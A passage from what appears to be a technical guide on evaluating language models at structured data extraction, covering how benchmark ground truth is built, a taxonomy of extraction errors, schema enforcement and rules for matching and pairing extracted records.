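The British trial report from the first section shows how this could happen. If every system reads 3/4/2023 as 4 March, then 4 March becomes the ground truth. A new system that correctly returns 3 April loses a point, while every system that reads the date in the American order gains one. Zhang and colleagues also audit finished ground truth by looking for cells where many systems' answers differ from it. This works well for finding isolated wrong labels, but when systems share a mistake, most of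 their answers match the wrong label and the audit misses it. To find shared mistakes, a person has to check a random sample of the cells on which the systems agreed.

How often do different models make the same mistake? *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a useful way to measure it. Take all the questions that at least one of two models got wrong, and find the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. This share is the product of two rates:

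shared wrong answers = J × E

J is the number of questions both models got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong. E is the share of the questions both got wrong on which they gave the same answer. In the second case above, J is 60/140 and E is 40/60, so their product is 40/140, or 29%. The paper compares this share with the share expected by chance, because every model is prone to some of the same wrong answers.

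Few measurements exist of how accurate extracted values are when models agree. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review article, reports results for two older models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on data from medical studies. Each model alone was right about 80% of the time, and the values they agreed on were right 94% of the time. About one agreed value in 17 still counted as wrong, though some of these errors may be in the human reference.

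Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. This makes agreement between models less reliable as ground truth, because anyone who uses it will naturally pick the most accurate models available. Choosing models from different developers should help, but the finding about accuracy suggests it won't remove the problem.

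The results in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* also suggest that models tend to miss the same questions, although the paper concludes that their error patterns diverge. It tested three models on 233 exam questions. GPT-5.1 got 5 wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 got 8 wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 9 wrong. The reported significance tests depend on how many questions one model in a pair got right and the other got wrong, so we can use them to infer the overlap. They imply that Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect each to share about 0.2 missed questions with GPT-5.1. However, the numbers are tiny, the models may have picked different wrong options, and a faulty exam key would also produce this pattern.

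The highest error correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the correlation for extraction, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, whereas the answer to an extraction question is usually on the page. Models are more likely to share extraction errors when the page is misleading, such as when two similar dates appear side by side, and those are also the cells where correct benchmark labels matter most.

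*ExtractBench* treats scanned forms more carefully. Up to five systems vote on each field, and if most leave it blank but one finds a value, the field goes to an adjudicating agent that must inspect the page. A person then reviews every field in all 169 forms, but sees the proposed value while doing so, so the review has the same anchoring problem.

### Generating documents from known answers

In the third method, a program fills a table with data and then produces a document containing those data, so the table serves as the ground truth. LlamaIndex used this method for the longest lists in *ExtractBench*, including the list of creditors and a list of unclaimed property with 26,725 rows. Zhang and colleagues took the layout from a real filing, and a coding agent wrote a program to reproduce it. The program can also read the exact position of each value from the finished PDF, so nobody has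 to draw boxes by hand.

The same company's newer benchmark, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), consists entirely of generated documents. Coding agents studied real documents and wrote 90 generators, which produced 100 documents with 144,141 values. Each generator draws names from fixed lists and picks dates and amounts within set ranges, then builds the document, the schema and the answers from the same data. Running it again with a different random seed gives a new document of the same kind.

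The generators can also calculate answers that appear nowhere on the page or depend on rules elsewhere in the document. One document imitates an investment manager's report of its shareholdings, followed by several amendments. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. One holding appears in four tables, and its correct value is the 164,865 in the last table, not the 181,170 in the first. The generator gets this answer by applying the amendments in order, whereas a human annotator could easily miss the note.

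The answers are exact if the code is right, but a bug can make many more of them wrong than an annotator's slip, which usually affects one cell. A system that overlooks the restatement gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong, and a generator with the same fault would put about as many wrong answers into the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues therefore check that quoted evidence appears where the ground truth places it. They also render a second version of some charts, with each curve in its own colour, to make the readings easier to verify. If the instructions can be interpreted in two ways, they accept both answers.

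For 91 of the 100 documents, at least one of the 18 systems tested reproduced every scored value, which would be very unlikely if the ground truth for those documents were wrong. The other nine documents may be hard, or their ground truth may contain errors.

#### When a language model writes the text

*StructText* (Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of a rendering program to generate text from existing tables, such as company accounts. The model first groups related columns based on ten sample rows, so revenue, net income and earnings per share might go into one report. It then writes a short passage for each row, and the row serves as the ground truth for that passage. This makes it easy to build a test set for any subject with existing tables, and the passages vary more than text from a template would.

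But a language model can drop or change a value as it writes. Kashyap and colleagues checked for this with automatic parsers, which found 92.4% of the numbers from the company accounts and 97.1% of those from the Wikidata tables in the generated text. If a number is missing from the text, the ground truth still includes a value that the document doesn't contain, and a model that correctly returns null loses a point. The parsers make mistakes too, so the true rates could be somewhat higher or lower. They also check only whether a number occurs, not whether it describes the right thing.

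In one example in the paper, the table row gives Apple's total assets at the end of December 2024 as about $36 billion, while the generated passage gives $344 billion. The error may be in the paper's illustration rather than in the dataset, but a benchmark containing this pair would mark a faithful extraction as wrong.

The team can remove some of these cases by dropping passages whose dates or numbers match the table poorly. With a threshold of 0.90 for date precision, more than half of the company reports remained. The filter also favours passages that a parser can process easily. In one case, it would penalise a passage for mentioning "fiscal year 2024", which was true but had no column of its own.

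#### Are the documents realistic?

Exact answers are of limited use if the documents don't resemble the user's own. Zhang and colleagues showed six volunteers pairs of pages, one from a real customer and one from a benchmark, and asked them to pick the real page or abstain. They picked it 37.9% of the time for *ExtractBench Pro* and 23.8% for the original *ExtractBench*, which also contains real documents. Zhang and colleagues treat anything well below 50%, the rate from guessing on every pair, as a sign of realism. But abstaining also lowers the rate. Someone who abstained on half the pairs and guessed on the rest would pick the real page 25% of the time. The panel was also very small, and its members were not experts.

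A page that looks real can still be unusually hard, and the *ExtractBench Pro* documents are hard on purpose. The team ran pilot systems on each candidate document and looked for tasks that few or none could extract perfectly. If a document was too easy, the team added more difficulties and tested it again. Some of the pilot systems also appeared in the final ranking.

Because of this selection, the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary documents, as the paper acknowledges. The ranking may also be unfair to the pilot systems. Suppose two equally good systems each fail on a random half of the candidate documents. If we keep only the documents on which the first one failed, it scores zero while the other scores 50%. The real bias against the pilot systems must be much smaller, because the team used several of them and many failures would have been common to all systems.

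Choosing documents that systems fail on also tends to select documents whose ground truth is wrong, since every system fails on those. The team therefore inspected errors that many systems shared, and found ambiguous instructions and rendering faults.

LlamaIndex also sells LlamaExtract, one of the systems it ranks. LlamaExtract came first on all three measures in *ExtractBench*. On *ExtractBench Pro*, its best version extracted 56 documents perfectly, behind Claude Code with Opus 5.5 (61) and Codex with GPT-6 Astra (59). The three-hour time limit LlamaIndex chose for the newer benchmark at least did not favour its own product, because Claude Code would have fallen to 51, below LlamaExtract, under the older benchmark's 30-minute limit. A vendor still decides which kinds of documents and difficulties to include, and it will know most about the kinds its own customers send. LlamaIndex has published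 the documents and scoring code for both benchmarks, so a competitor or customer can check the answers and rerun the comparison on a different mix of documents.

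## What kinds of errors do language models make?

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy figure can make quite different kinds of errors. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared systems that mark the names of people, organisations and places in news reports. BERT-MRC, an older kind of model, had an F1 of 93.0%, and LLaMA3.1-8B, a language model with extra training for the task, had 93.9%. Missed names made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors but only 13.7% of LLaMA's. LLaMA more often gave a name the wrong label or marked words that weren't names.

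To compare systems in this way, evaluators need a list of error classes and a rule for choosing between them.

### The classes

The basic categories go back to the Message Understanding Conferences. The scoring program that Chinchor and Sundheim describe put each field that was not blank on both sides into one of five categories:

- correct: the output matches the answer key
- partial: the output matches the key in part, and earns half credit
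- incorrect: both hold a value, but the values don't match
- spurious: the output holds a value and the key is blank
- missing: the key holds a value and the output is blank

A program can assign these categories without opening the document, but "incorrect" covers errors that need different fixes, such as a misread digit, a date converted in the wrong order and a number copied from the neighbouring row. Someone has to look at the page to tell these errors apart. The classes below separate them, and most of the examples come from the invented trial report in the first section.

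| Class | Example | MUC category |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The article names the country, but the output has null | missing |
| Hallucinated value | The article names no funder, but the output has "Pfizer" | spurious |
| Wrong value | The article gives 12 patients with nausea, and the output has 21 | incorrect |
| Mis-normalised value | 3 April 2023 becomes 2023-03-04 | incorrect |
| Misplaced value | The number of patients with headache appears in the nausea record | incorrect or spurious |
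| Over-extended text | "struck by unsecured work tools" instead of "unsecured work tools" | partial |
| Under-extended text | "DAS28" instead of "DAS28 at 24 weeks" | partial |
| Missing record | The list of adverse events has no entry for rash | missing |
| Invented record | The list has an entry for dizziness, which the article never mentions | spurious |
| Split record | One entry has "nausea" without a number, and another has 12 without a name | missing and spurious |
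| Merged record | One entry reads "headache and rash, 10" | incorrect and missing |
| Malformed or truncated output | The output breaks off in the middle of the list | none |

Mis-normalised values are easy to overlook because the model found the right place on the page. The model can swap the day and month, change the unit (100 meV becomes 100 eV, a thousand times larger), or ignore the scale (a table is headed "in thousands", but the output has the printed figure). Accountants often print losses in parentheses, so a model that turns (250) into 250 gets the sign wrong. A model might also use the country code CH for China, although it stands for Switzerland.

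A model can copy the digits of a value correctly and still get its meaning wrong. *ArticleMiner* (Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara, 2026), which describes a system for extracting data from scientific papers, gives an example from geochemistry. An entry of "<0.5" for gold means that the sample contained less gold than the instrument could detect. The paper's convention is to store this as −0.5, where the minus sign marks a detection limit. If a model writes 0.5 instead, a search for samples with measurable gold will wrongly include this one.

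### Choosing one class for each error

Several classes can fit the same error. The 21 patients with nausea look like a misreading of 12, but the article doesn't support the number 21 either, so someone could also call it hallucinated. Asking the questions in a fixed order, and stopping at the first class that fits, puts each error in one class:

1. Can a program read the output? If not, the output is malformed or truncated, and there are no cells to classify.
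2. Pair the extracted records with the gold records, then list every record without a partner and every cell that doesn't match. Check each one against the document. If the document supports the output, the label is at fault and the case goes to an adjudicator.
3. Does the error concern a whole record? Then it is missing, invented, split or merged. Classify it once, without going through its cells.
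4. Is the output cell empty? Then it is an omission.
5. Did the model find the right value but convert it wrongly? Then it is mis-normalised.
6. Did the model take the right passage but include too much or too little of it? Then the text is over-extended or under-extended.
7. Does the document give this value for another field or another record? Then it is misplaced.
8. Does the document state any value for this field? If so, the output is a wrong value. If not, it is a hallucinated value.

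The model made five of these errors on the trial report. The start date is mis-normalised because the model read 3/4/2023 with the month first. The country is omitted. The funder is hallucinated, because the article names no funder and "Pfizer" appears nowhere in it. If the article had mentioned Pfizer as the maker of the tablets, the funder would be misplaced instead. The nausea count is a wrong value, assuming no other figure in the article is 21. The rash entry is a missing record. The model also reworded the primary outcome, and whether that is an error depends on the matching rule.

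If the rewording is accepted as correct, the MUC categories for the 14 cells are 7 correct, 2 incorrect, 1 spurious and 3 missing, with one cell blank in both the output and the ground truth. Six cells are faulty, but there are only five errors, because the missing rash record has two cells. If each record had 20 fields, one missing record would add 20 missing cells. An evaluator who counts cells will therefore report a larger share of omissions than one who counts records.

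Misplaced values also inflate cell-by-cell error counts, since the model often leaves the right field empty and fills the wrong one. Arda and colleagues found this in cells where systems that divide the work into steps did worse than a single model call. One of these systems splits the 30 metadata fields among five calls. It left 13 of the sampled cells empty, and for 5 of these, another call had put the information in a different field. Another system, an agent that reads and searches the paper over several turns, left 15 cells empty. For 8 of these, it had reported the information under another field or mentioned it while explaining why it left the field blank. A cell-by-cell count treats these cells as omissions even though the model had found the information.

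### When is a value hallucinated?

Ferguson and colleagues classify errors by comparing the output with the gold record, without going back to the document. Their scoring program records each field as present, null or MISSING (absent from the output). An error is an omission if the gold record has a value and the field is MISSING from the output, and a hallucination if the gold record is null and the output has a value. They distinguish the two because an omission loses true information, whereas a hallucination may add false information.

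Separating null from MISSING helps find the cause of an error, since an absent field suggests that the model skipped it or stopped early. *LLMStructBench* instead counts both as missing values and also counts absent fields separately, so one absent field adds to two tallies.

The hallucination rule is less satisfactory. When the model returns a value where the gold record has a null, Ferguson and colleagues describe the value as "fabricated", but the null shows only that the annotator entered no value. The model may have made the value up, taken it from a passage about something else, or found a value that the annotator overlooked. Only the first is fabrication, and the third isn't a model error. The distinction matters most for schemas with many empty fields. In *CroissantMiner*, for example, 27.7% of the gold cells are null, and under this rule any value the model returned for one of them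 would count as a hallucination.

*ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies hallucinations by checking answers against the document instead of the label. Models were asked to copy the passages that explain the causes of construction accidents from 530 reports by the US workplace safety agency. A wrong answer counts as hallucinated if a program can't find it anywhere in the report, ignoring capitalization and small formatting differences. This works well when models are supposed to copy text, but it would work badly for the trial report, because even the correct number of patients, 124, never appears in the article.

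The two rules often disagree:

| Error | Procedure above | Gold is null | Text is not in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder "Pfizer", which the article never mentions | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Funder "Pfizer", which the article mentions as the drug's maker | misplaced | hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| Start date 2023-03-04 | mis-normalised | not hallucinated | hallucinated |
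| 21 patients with nausea instead of 12 | wrong value | not hallucinated | hallucinated |

So it makes little sense to compare the hallucination rates of two studies without first checking that they used the same rule.

Using null for every missing value can also hide differences that matter to the user. In the geochemistry data, Jahin and colleagues leave a cell blank if nobody measured the element. They enter −99999 if the laboratory measured it and found less than the detection limit, but the paper doesn't give the limit. If a model returned null in both cases, the user couldn't tell whether the element had been measured.

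### Shares and counts

Most studies report each class as a share of all errors. A share can rise because that kind of error became more common or because the other kinds became rarer. Jahin and colleagues give a good example. They compared ArticleMiner with a simple prompt containing three worked examples, using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) for both. The task was to extract the compositions of glasses from 111 materials-science papers. The percentages and totals are theirs, and the counts follow from them:

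| | ArticleMiner | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,721 | 2,697 |
| Omissions, as a share of errors | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Omissions, as a count | about 1,585 | about 2,036 |
| Values that match nothing in the gold, as a share of errors | 2.7% | 12.1% |
| Values that match nothing in the gold, as a count | about 46 | about 326 |

ArticleMiner missed about 450 fewer values than the simple prompt, even though omissions make up a larger share of its errors. Most of its errors are omissions because it removed most of the other kinds. Of the 4,755 values in the ground truth, ArticleMiner missed about a third and the simple prompt about 43%. These rates are easier to compare between systems than shares of errors because they use the number of values in the ground truth as the denominator.

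The total number of errors can also mislead. On tables from nine drug-discovery papers, ArticleMiner made 704 errors and the simple prompt made 440, yet ArticleMiner's F1 was about twice as high (32.1% against 15.8%). The simple prompt returned few values, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. About 312 of its errors were omissions, against about 113 for ArticleMiner. ArticleMiner returned about 400 values that matched nothing in the ground truth. Jahin and colleagues call these "over-extraction", which is a different error from over-extended text.

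### Misplaced values outnumber invented ones

Discussions of language-model errors tend to focus on hallucination, but in most of these studies it accounts for a small part of the errors.

In *CroissantMiner*, annotators gave 9,595 ratings to Claude Sonnet 4.5's draft answers. In 1,592 of these, they judged the answer partly or wholly wrong and gave a reason. They marked the answer as incomplete in 43.0% of those 1,592 ratings, as belonging to the wrong section in 19.5%, and as hallucinated in 9.7% (about 1.6% of all ratings). The rest cited the wrong level of detail, a format error or some other fault.

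These totals count ratings, not cells, so a cell flagged by three people counts three times. The list of reasons has no entry for a value the model left out, so "incomplete" may cover some omissions as well as text that was too short. Arda and colleagues had reasons to expect few hallucinations. They chose Sonnet 4.5 for the drafts partly because it produced the fewest hallucinated fields in a pilot, and they instructed it to return null when the paper gave no information. Wrong-section errors are the most common error for the "publisher" field, but the annotators could not agree on what that field meant, so some of these errors are doubtful.

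The same study suggests that guarding against hallucination can make a system omit information that is in the paper. One of its systems was told to fill a field only if the paper discussed it explicitly, and a later step deleted long answers whose supporting quote was not in the paper. This system left 14.8% of the documented long-text fields empty, compared with 2.4% for a single call that read the whole paper. The other systems that split up the work did not have the same safeguards but still left between 10.9% and 13.4% empty, so the safeguards probably explain only part of the difference.

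Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, give the most detailed breakdown. They ran 12 variants of five extraction tools on 200 randomly chosen papers to find bandgaps, a basic property of semiconductors. They then sorted the false positives into seven classes, with up to two classes for each extracted record:

| Class in the study | Count | Closest class above |
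|---|---|---|
| Wrong value: a number from the paper that isn't a bandgap | 461 | misplaced value |
| Wrong material: the paper gives no bandgap for it | 394 | misplaced value |
| Insufficient description of the material | 294 | under-extended text |
| Hallucination: the material or value is not in the paper | 265 | hallucinated value |
| Inaccurate value, such as 1.45 eV for "~1.45 eV" | 114 | mis-normalised value |
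| Wrong unit | 40 | mis-normalised value |
| Wrong pairing: two materials have exchanged values | 14 | misplaced value |

Misplaced values account for 55% of the labels and hallucinations for 17%. The models usually extracted a real number or material from the paper but misidentified it.

However, these totals come from weak tools. The variants returned 1,126 false positives, 712 of them from the three variants built on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. One of the five tools doesn't use a language model. The table also leaves out omissions, which were the bigger problem. The papers contained 220 bandgap records, and the best variant found 43 of them. Together, the 12 variants missed records 2,322 times. Some of these misses also appear in the table, since a record with the wrong unit counts as both a false positive and a miss. But even if every false positive was a failed attempt at a missed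 record, the tools returned nothing for about 1,200 of the misses.

The accident reports give a similar picture for the stronger models. Nguyen and colleagues had each model either extract all the causal factors together or go through them one at a time. The figures are percentages of each model's errors:

| Model and method | Not in the report | Wrong passage | Wrong factor | Too long | Too short |
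|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, together | 2.4 | 49.6 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, one at a time | 2.0 | 52.5 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B, together | 28.8 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B, one at a time | 87.4 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

For Qwen3.5-27B, about half of the errors were passages from the report that matched none of the evidence the annotators had marked. Some of these may be reasonable evidence that the annotators chose not to mark. The much smaller Llama model often returned text that wasn't in the report. The figures combine results from prompts with 0 to 40 worked examples. Without examples, the Llama model could barely do the task, so the figures overstate how often it would invent text under a good prompt.

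When Qwen3.5-27B went through the factors one at a time, the share of evidence under the wrong factor rose from 6.3% to 17.6%. Something similar happened in *CroissantMiner* when separate calls handled different fields. A model given only one field's description may put a passage there even though it fits another field better. Accuracy also fell in both studies when the task was split up, at least under exact matching, so the number of misplaced passages probably rose along with their share.

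### The same model makes different errors on different texts

Could we describe a model by its typical errors? Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, found that the mix changes a great deal with the text and the prompt. They had language models label names and technical terms in four existing datasets and compared the labels with human ones. These are some of their results for one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All columns after F1 are percentages of its errors:

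| Text | Prompt | F1 | Missed | Spurious | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | with schema | 85.0 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| News | automatically refined | 80.5 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 50.2 | 10.2 |
| News | basic | 75.1 | 17.0 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia | with schema | 79.6 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 16.6 |
| Biomedical abstracts | with schema | 74.1 | 63.0 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 18.2 |

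On news text, the model's most common error with the basic prompt was to mark something that wasn't a name, while with the refined prompt it was to give a name the wrong type. On biomedical abstracts, the model almost never chose the wrong type, but the only types were diseases and chemicals, which are hard to confuse. The news labels include people, organisations, places and a miscellaneous category, so there are more wrong types to choose from.

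A model can understand the text and still make errors because it doesn't follow the schema. In Zhan and colleagues' study, wrong types made up 38.2% of LLaMA3.1-8B's errors. In one example, the model labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a place, a sensible reading, since the Permian Basin is an oil-producing region in Texas. But the annotation guidelines put adjectives that come from names in the miscellaneous category. Zhan and colleagues suggest that what the model learned in training often conflicts with such rules.

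Another 25.2% of its errors were words that it marked as names although the annotators had not. The paper's example is "Super 12", a rugby competition, which many readers would consider a name. The dataset has known labelling mistakes, so the annotators may have been wrong in some of these cases. Neither LLaMA nor BERT-MRC ever returned a name that wasn't in the sentence.

### Valid structure and wrong values

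Malformed output is the easiest error to detect, because a program that tries to read it will fail. Developers can often prevent it by giving the model's software the schema and letting it block any output that doesn't conform. *LLMStructBench* shows what this does to the other errors. It compared prompts that contain the schema and an example with the same prompts plus enforcement of the schema, on 995 emails and 22 openly available models:

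| | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Unreadable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated unreadable outputs and cut missing values by more than half, but the number of wrong values and extra fields rose by 46%. Part of this rise comes from how errors are counted, because an unreadable output has no values to mark as wrong, and almost 1,600 of those outputs became readable. Most of them came from one family of small models, whose values were probably poor.

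This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of perfect records fell slightly even though many more outputs were readable. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 14B, which produced only one unreadable output without enforcement. Its perfect records fell from 433 to 364 with enforcement, so enforcing the structure made some of its correct answers wrong.

The emails also limit which errors can occur. Each one contains all the information its schema requires, so a model cannot invent a value for a field that should be empty. This helps explain why wrong values are the most common error. More than 90% of the faulty records from the larger DeepSeek models contained at least one wrong value.

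With longer schemas, enforcement can fail altogether. Ferguson and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025, on 35 documents, which made 210 attempts. Without enforcement, 103 of the outputs were unusable:

| Fault | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 |
| Stray comma before a closing bracket | 31 |
| PDF over the provider's page limit | 20 |
| Output broke off | 9 |
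| Input too long for the model | 2 |

These faults have little in common. An output with a stray comma may contain every value, and a few lines of code could repair it, but nothing can recover the rest of a list that was cut off. The 20 outputs lost to the page limit don't measure how well the models extract information, because the provider rejected the documents before they reached the models.

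The number of usable outputs fell from 107 to 77 when the schema was enforced, even though enforcement should have prevented the stray commas. Providers support only some features of the schema language and may reject schemas that are too complex. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 usable outputs out of 42 without enforcement. No model produced a usable record for company financial reports with or without enforcement, because that schema has 369 fields. The schemas in *LLMStructBench* have about ten fields at most, which probably explains why enforcement worked much better there.

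There is only weak evidence that enforcement makes models less accurate. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that it does, because GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. But on the same ten documents, the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rose by two to four points, and GPT-5 lost 22 fields, about as many as it would lose if two of its outputs were unusable.

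## When does an extracted value count as a match?

In the trial report from the first section, the gold record gives the primary outcome as "DAS28 at 24 weeks", and the model returned "Disease Activity Score in 28 joints, week 24". A rheumatologist would call these the same outcome, but a program that compares characters would count an error. Evaluators need a rule for such cases, but any rule can accept a wrong value or reject a right one. Loosening the rule usually reduces wrong rejections and increases wrong acceptances.

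### Comparing two values

Six kinds of rule are common. The examples in the table are invented, except for the last row.

| Rule | Accepts a value if | Wrong value it accepts | Right value it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | every character is the same | "Georgia" (the country) for "Georgia" (the US state) | "15 mg weekly" for "15 mg a week" |
| Match after normalisation | the values are the same once both are in a standard form | "5 MW" for "5 mW", if the program ignores capitals | "1,000" for 1000, if it leaves commas in |
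| Numeric tolerance | the numbers differ by less than a set margin, here 0.1% | the year 2025 for 2023 | 1.25 million for 1,253,000 |
| Edit distance | few single-character changes turn one into the other | "hypertension" for "hypotension" | "UK" for "United Kingdom" |
| Token overlap | they share enough words | "placebo better than drug" for "drug better than placebo" | the reworded DAS28 outcome |
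| LLM judge | a language model decides that they mean the same | "oral" for "oral gavage" | "intragastric" for "oral gavage", if the model doesn't know the term |

Normalisation is meant to remove differences that don't matter, but which ones matter depends on the field. Ignoring capitals is safe for country names, but it makes megawatts (MW) match milliwatts (mW), which are a billion times smaller. Removing punctuation is safe for most names, but it turns 1.5 into 15.

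A tolerance suits amounts that a document rounds in one place and prints in full in another, but it doesn't suit every number. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the year 2021 would match 2023, because 0.1% of 2023 is about two.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tables*, a benchmark in which models build whole databases from long documents, convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

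similarity(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here d is the edit distance and |a| is the number of characters in a. Changing "hypotension" to "hypertension" takes two edits, and the longer word has 12 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* uses a threshold of 0.8 for its fuzzy text rule, so it would accept the opposite diagnosis. Liang and colleagues require 0.9, which would reject it. But a ClinicalTrials.gov registration number has 11 characters, so one with a single wrong digit scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, and passes even the stricter threshold.

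Token overlap compares words instead of characters. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers*, a guide from the university's research computing staff, divides the number of words that appear in both strings by the number that appear in either. "Food Channel" and "Food Network" share one of three words, so they score 0.33. Token F1, which Arda and colleagues use for three short text fields in *CroissantMiner*, divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both strings, so the same pair scores 0.5. Both measures ignore word order, so the reversed trial result in the table gets a perfect score. The two versions of the DAS28 outcome share only the number 24 and score 0.09 on the Stanford measure.

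Partial scores can also reward guessing. The Stanford team asked models to read television listings in scanned newspapers and to return null if the print was illegible. On the hardest task, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned null and scored 0%. Other models made up a programme title and scored above zero, because an invented title shares some characters with the real one. A pass mark would remove the credit for such guesses, but they would then score the same as a null.

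### Choosing a rule for each field

No single rule suits a whole record, since an account number and a summary of a study's limitations can't sensibly share one. Ferguson and colleagues therefore write the scoring rule into the schema itself. Alongside its type and description, each field names one of a set of ready-made rules:

- exact match for identifiers and codes
- match without regard to capitals for units and fixed categories
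- edit distance for text that may contain typing errors
- an LLM judge for free text
- exact equality for counts, and a 0.1% tolerance for amounts
- exact equality for yes/no fields
- an LLM judge to pair up the records in a list

In a credit agreement, for example, the agreement's ID has to match exactly, the loan amount can differ slightly, and "ABC Corp" counts as a match for "ABC Corporation". The author of the schema can also give the judge instructions for a field, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equal. This lets people who know the subject decide what counts as correct without writing code. But the score then depends on dozens of small choices, so two teams with different settings can get different scores for the same output, and a team can raise its score by adjusting the settings after seeing its results.

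LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* (Zhang and colleagues) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its program converts dates to ISO format, collapses extra spaces and then requires exact equality. Capitals and punctuation count, numbers must match exactly, and the text "1,000" doesn't equal the number 1000. A list of plain values inside a record must be in the right order. The scoring uses no language model, so the same output always gets the same score.

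They allow some exceptions, all set before scoring. Zhang and colleagues score two free-text fields by edit distance to make their results comparable with those of another benchmark. On scanned forms, individual fields can allow small differences, so a blank checkbox may count as either false or null, and phone numbers may match on their last ten digits. A field can also list several acceptable answers.

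This strict rule works because Zhang and colleagues wrote every field to have one predictable value, which isn't possible for open-ended fields. In *CroissantMiner*, 20 of the 30 fields are mostly long descriptions, such as how the creators collected their data, and hardly any correct answer would match the label word for word. Arda and colleagues use a judge for these 20 fields, exact match after normalisation for seven others and token F1 for the remaining three.

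Scores are hard to compare across fields that use different matching rules. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.676 on the ten shorter fields, which were scored by exact match, and 0.711 on the 20 that the judge scored. The judge gives half credit for a near miss and exact match gives none, so Arda and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. The gap may not mean that the model is better at summarizing than at copying.

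A matching rule also can't make up for a vague instruction. In the Stanford listings, one entry reads "Baywatch Hawaii", followed by the episode title "Shark Island" and codes for repeats, stereo and captions. A model told to extract "the first program" could reasonably return the series title alone, the series and episode titles, or the whole entry. If the label is the series title, an answer that adds the episode title would score 0.5 on word overlap. The Stanford team kept separate ground truth for each version of the prompt, so the label always had the form requested in the prompt.

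### Pairing up repeated records

Before a program can compare the cells in a list, it has to decide which output record goes with which gold record. The simplest method is to pair them by position, but this fails when the model leaves out a record. If a list has 100 different records and the model skips the second but copies the rest perfectly, only the first is still in the right position, and the other 98 it copied count as wrong.

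Pairing by key avoids this. The program pairs records that have the same value in an identifying field, such as a claim number. Zhang and colleagues use keys when they compare several systems' outputs to build the ground truth. In scoring, however, if a model misreads one digit of a claim number, the record has no partner and every correct value in it counts as an error. Liang and colleagues avoid keys because the identifiers in a database often don't appear in the documents, so each model has to invent its own.

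A third method compares every gold record with every output record and chooses the pairing with the fewest mismatches overall. For the adverse events in the trial report, the cost of each pair is the number of cells that differ:

| | Output: headache, 7 | Output: nausea, 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: nausea, 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gold: headache, 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Gold: rash, 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each record can have at most one partner. The pairing with the lowest total mismatch score matches headache with headache (score 0) and nausea with nausea (score 1), for a total of 1, and leaves rash without a partner. This example has only six possible pairings, which we could check by hand, but two lists of ten records have 3,628,800. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total without trying them all. Zhang and colleagues use a method of this kind, and if a record contains a list of its own, they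 repeat the process inside each pair.

Liang and colleagues describe their method as maximum weight matching, but it takes a shortcut. It pairs the two most similar records first, then the most similar two that remain, and so on. This doesn't always give the best total, as an invented example with four fields shows:

| | Output: headache, drug arm, mild, 5 | Output: headache, drug arm, severe, 9 |
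|---|---|---|
| Gold: headache, drug arm, mild, 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Gold: nausea, placebo arm, mild, 5 | 2 | 4 |

Matching the closest pair of records first leaves one wrong cell in that pair and four in the other, so three of the eight cells are correct. The pairing with the fewest errors overall has two wrong cells in each pair, so four are correct. But the first result seems more sensible, because the first output record looks like the gold headache record with a wrong number. The second pairing gains a correct cell by matching a headache record to a nausea record that happens to share "mild" and "5".

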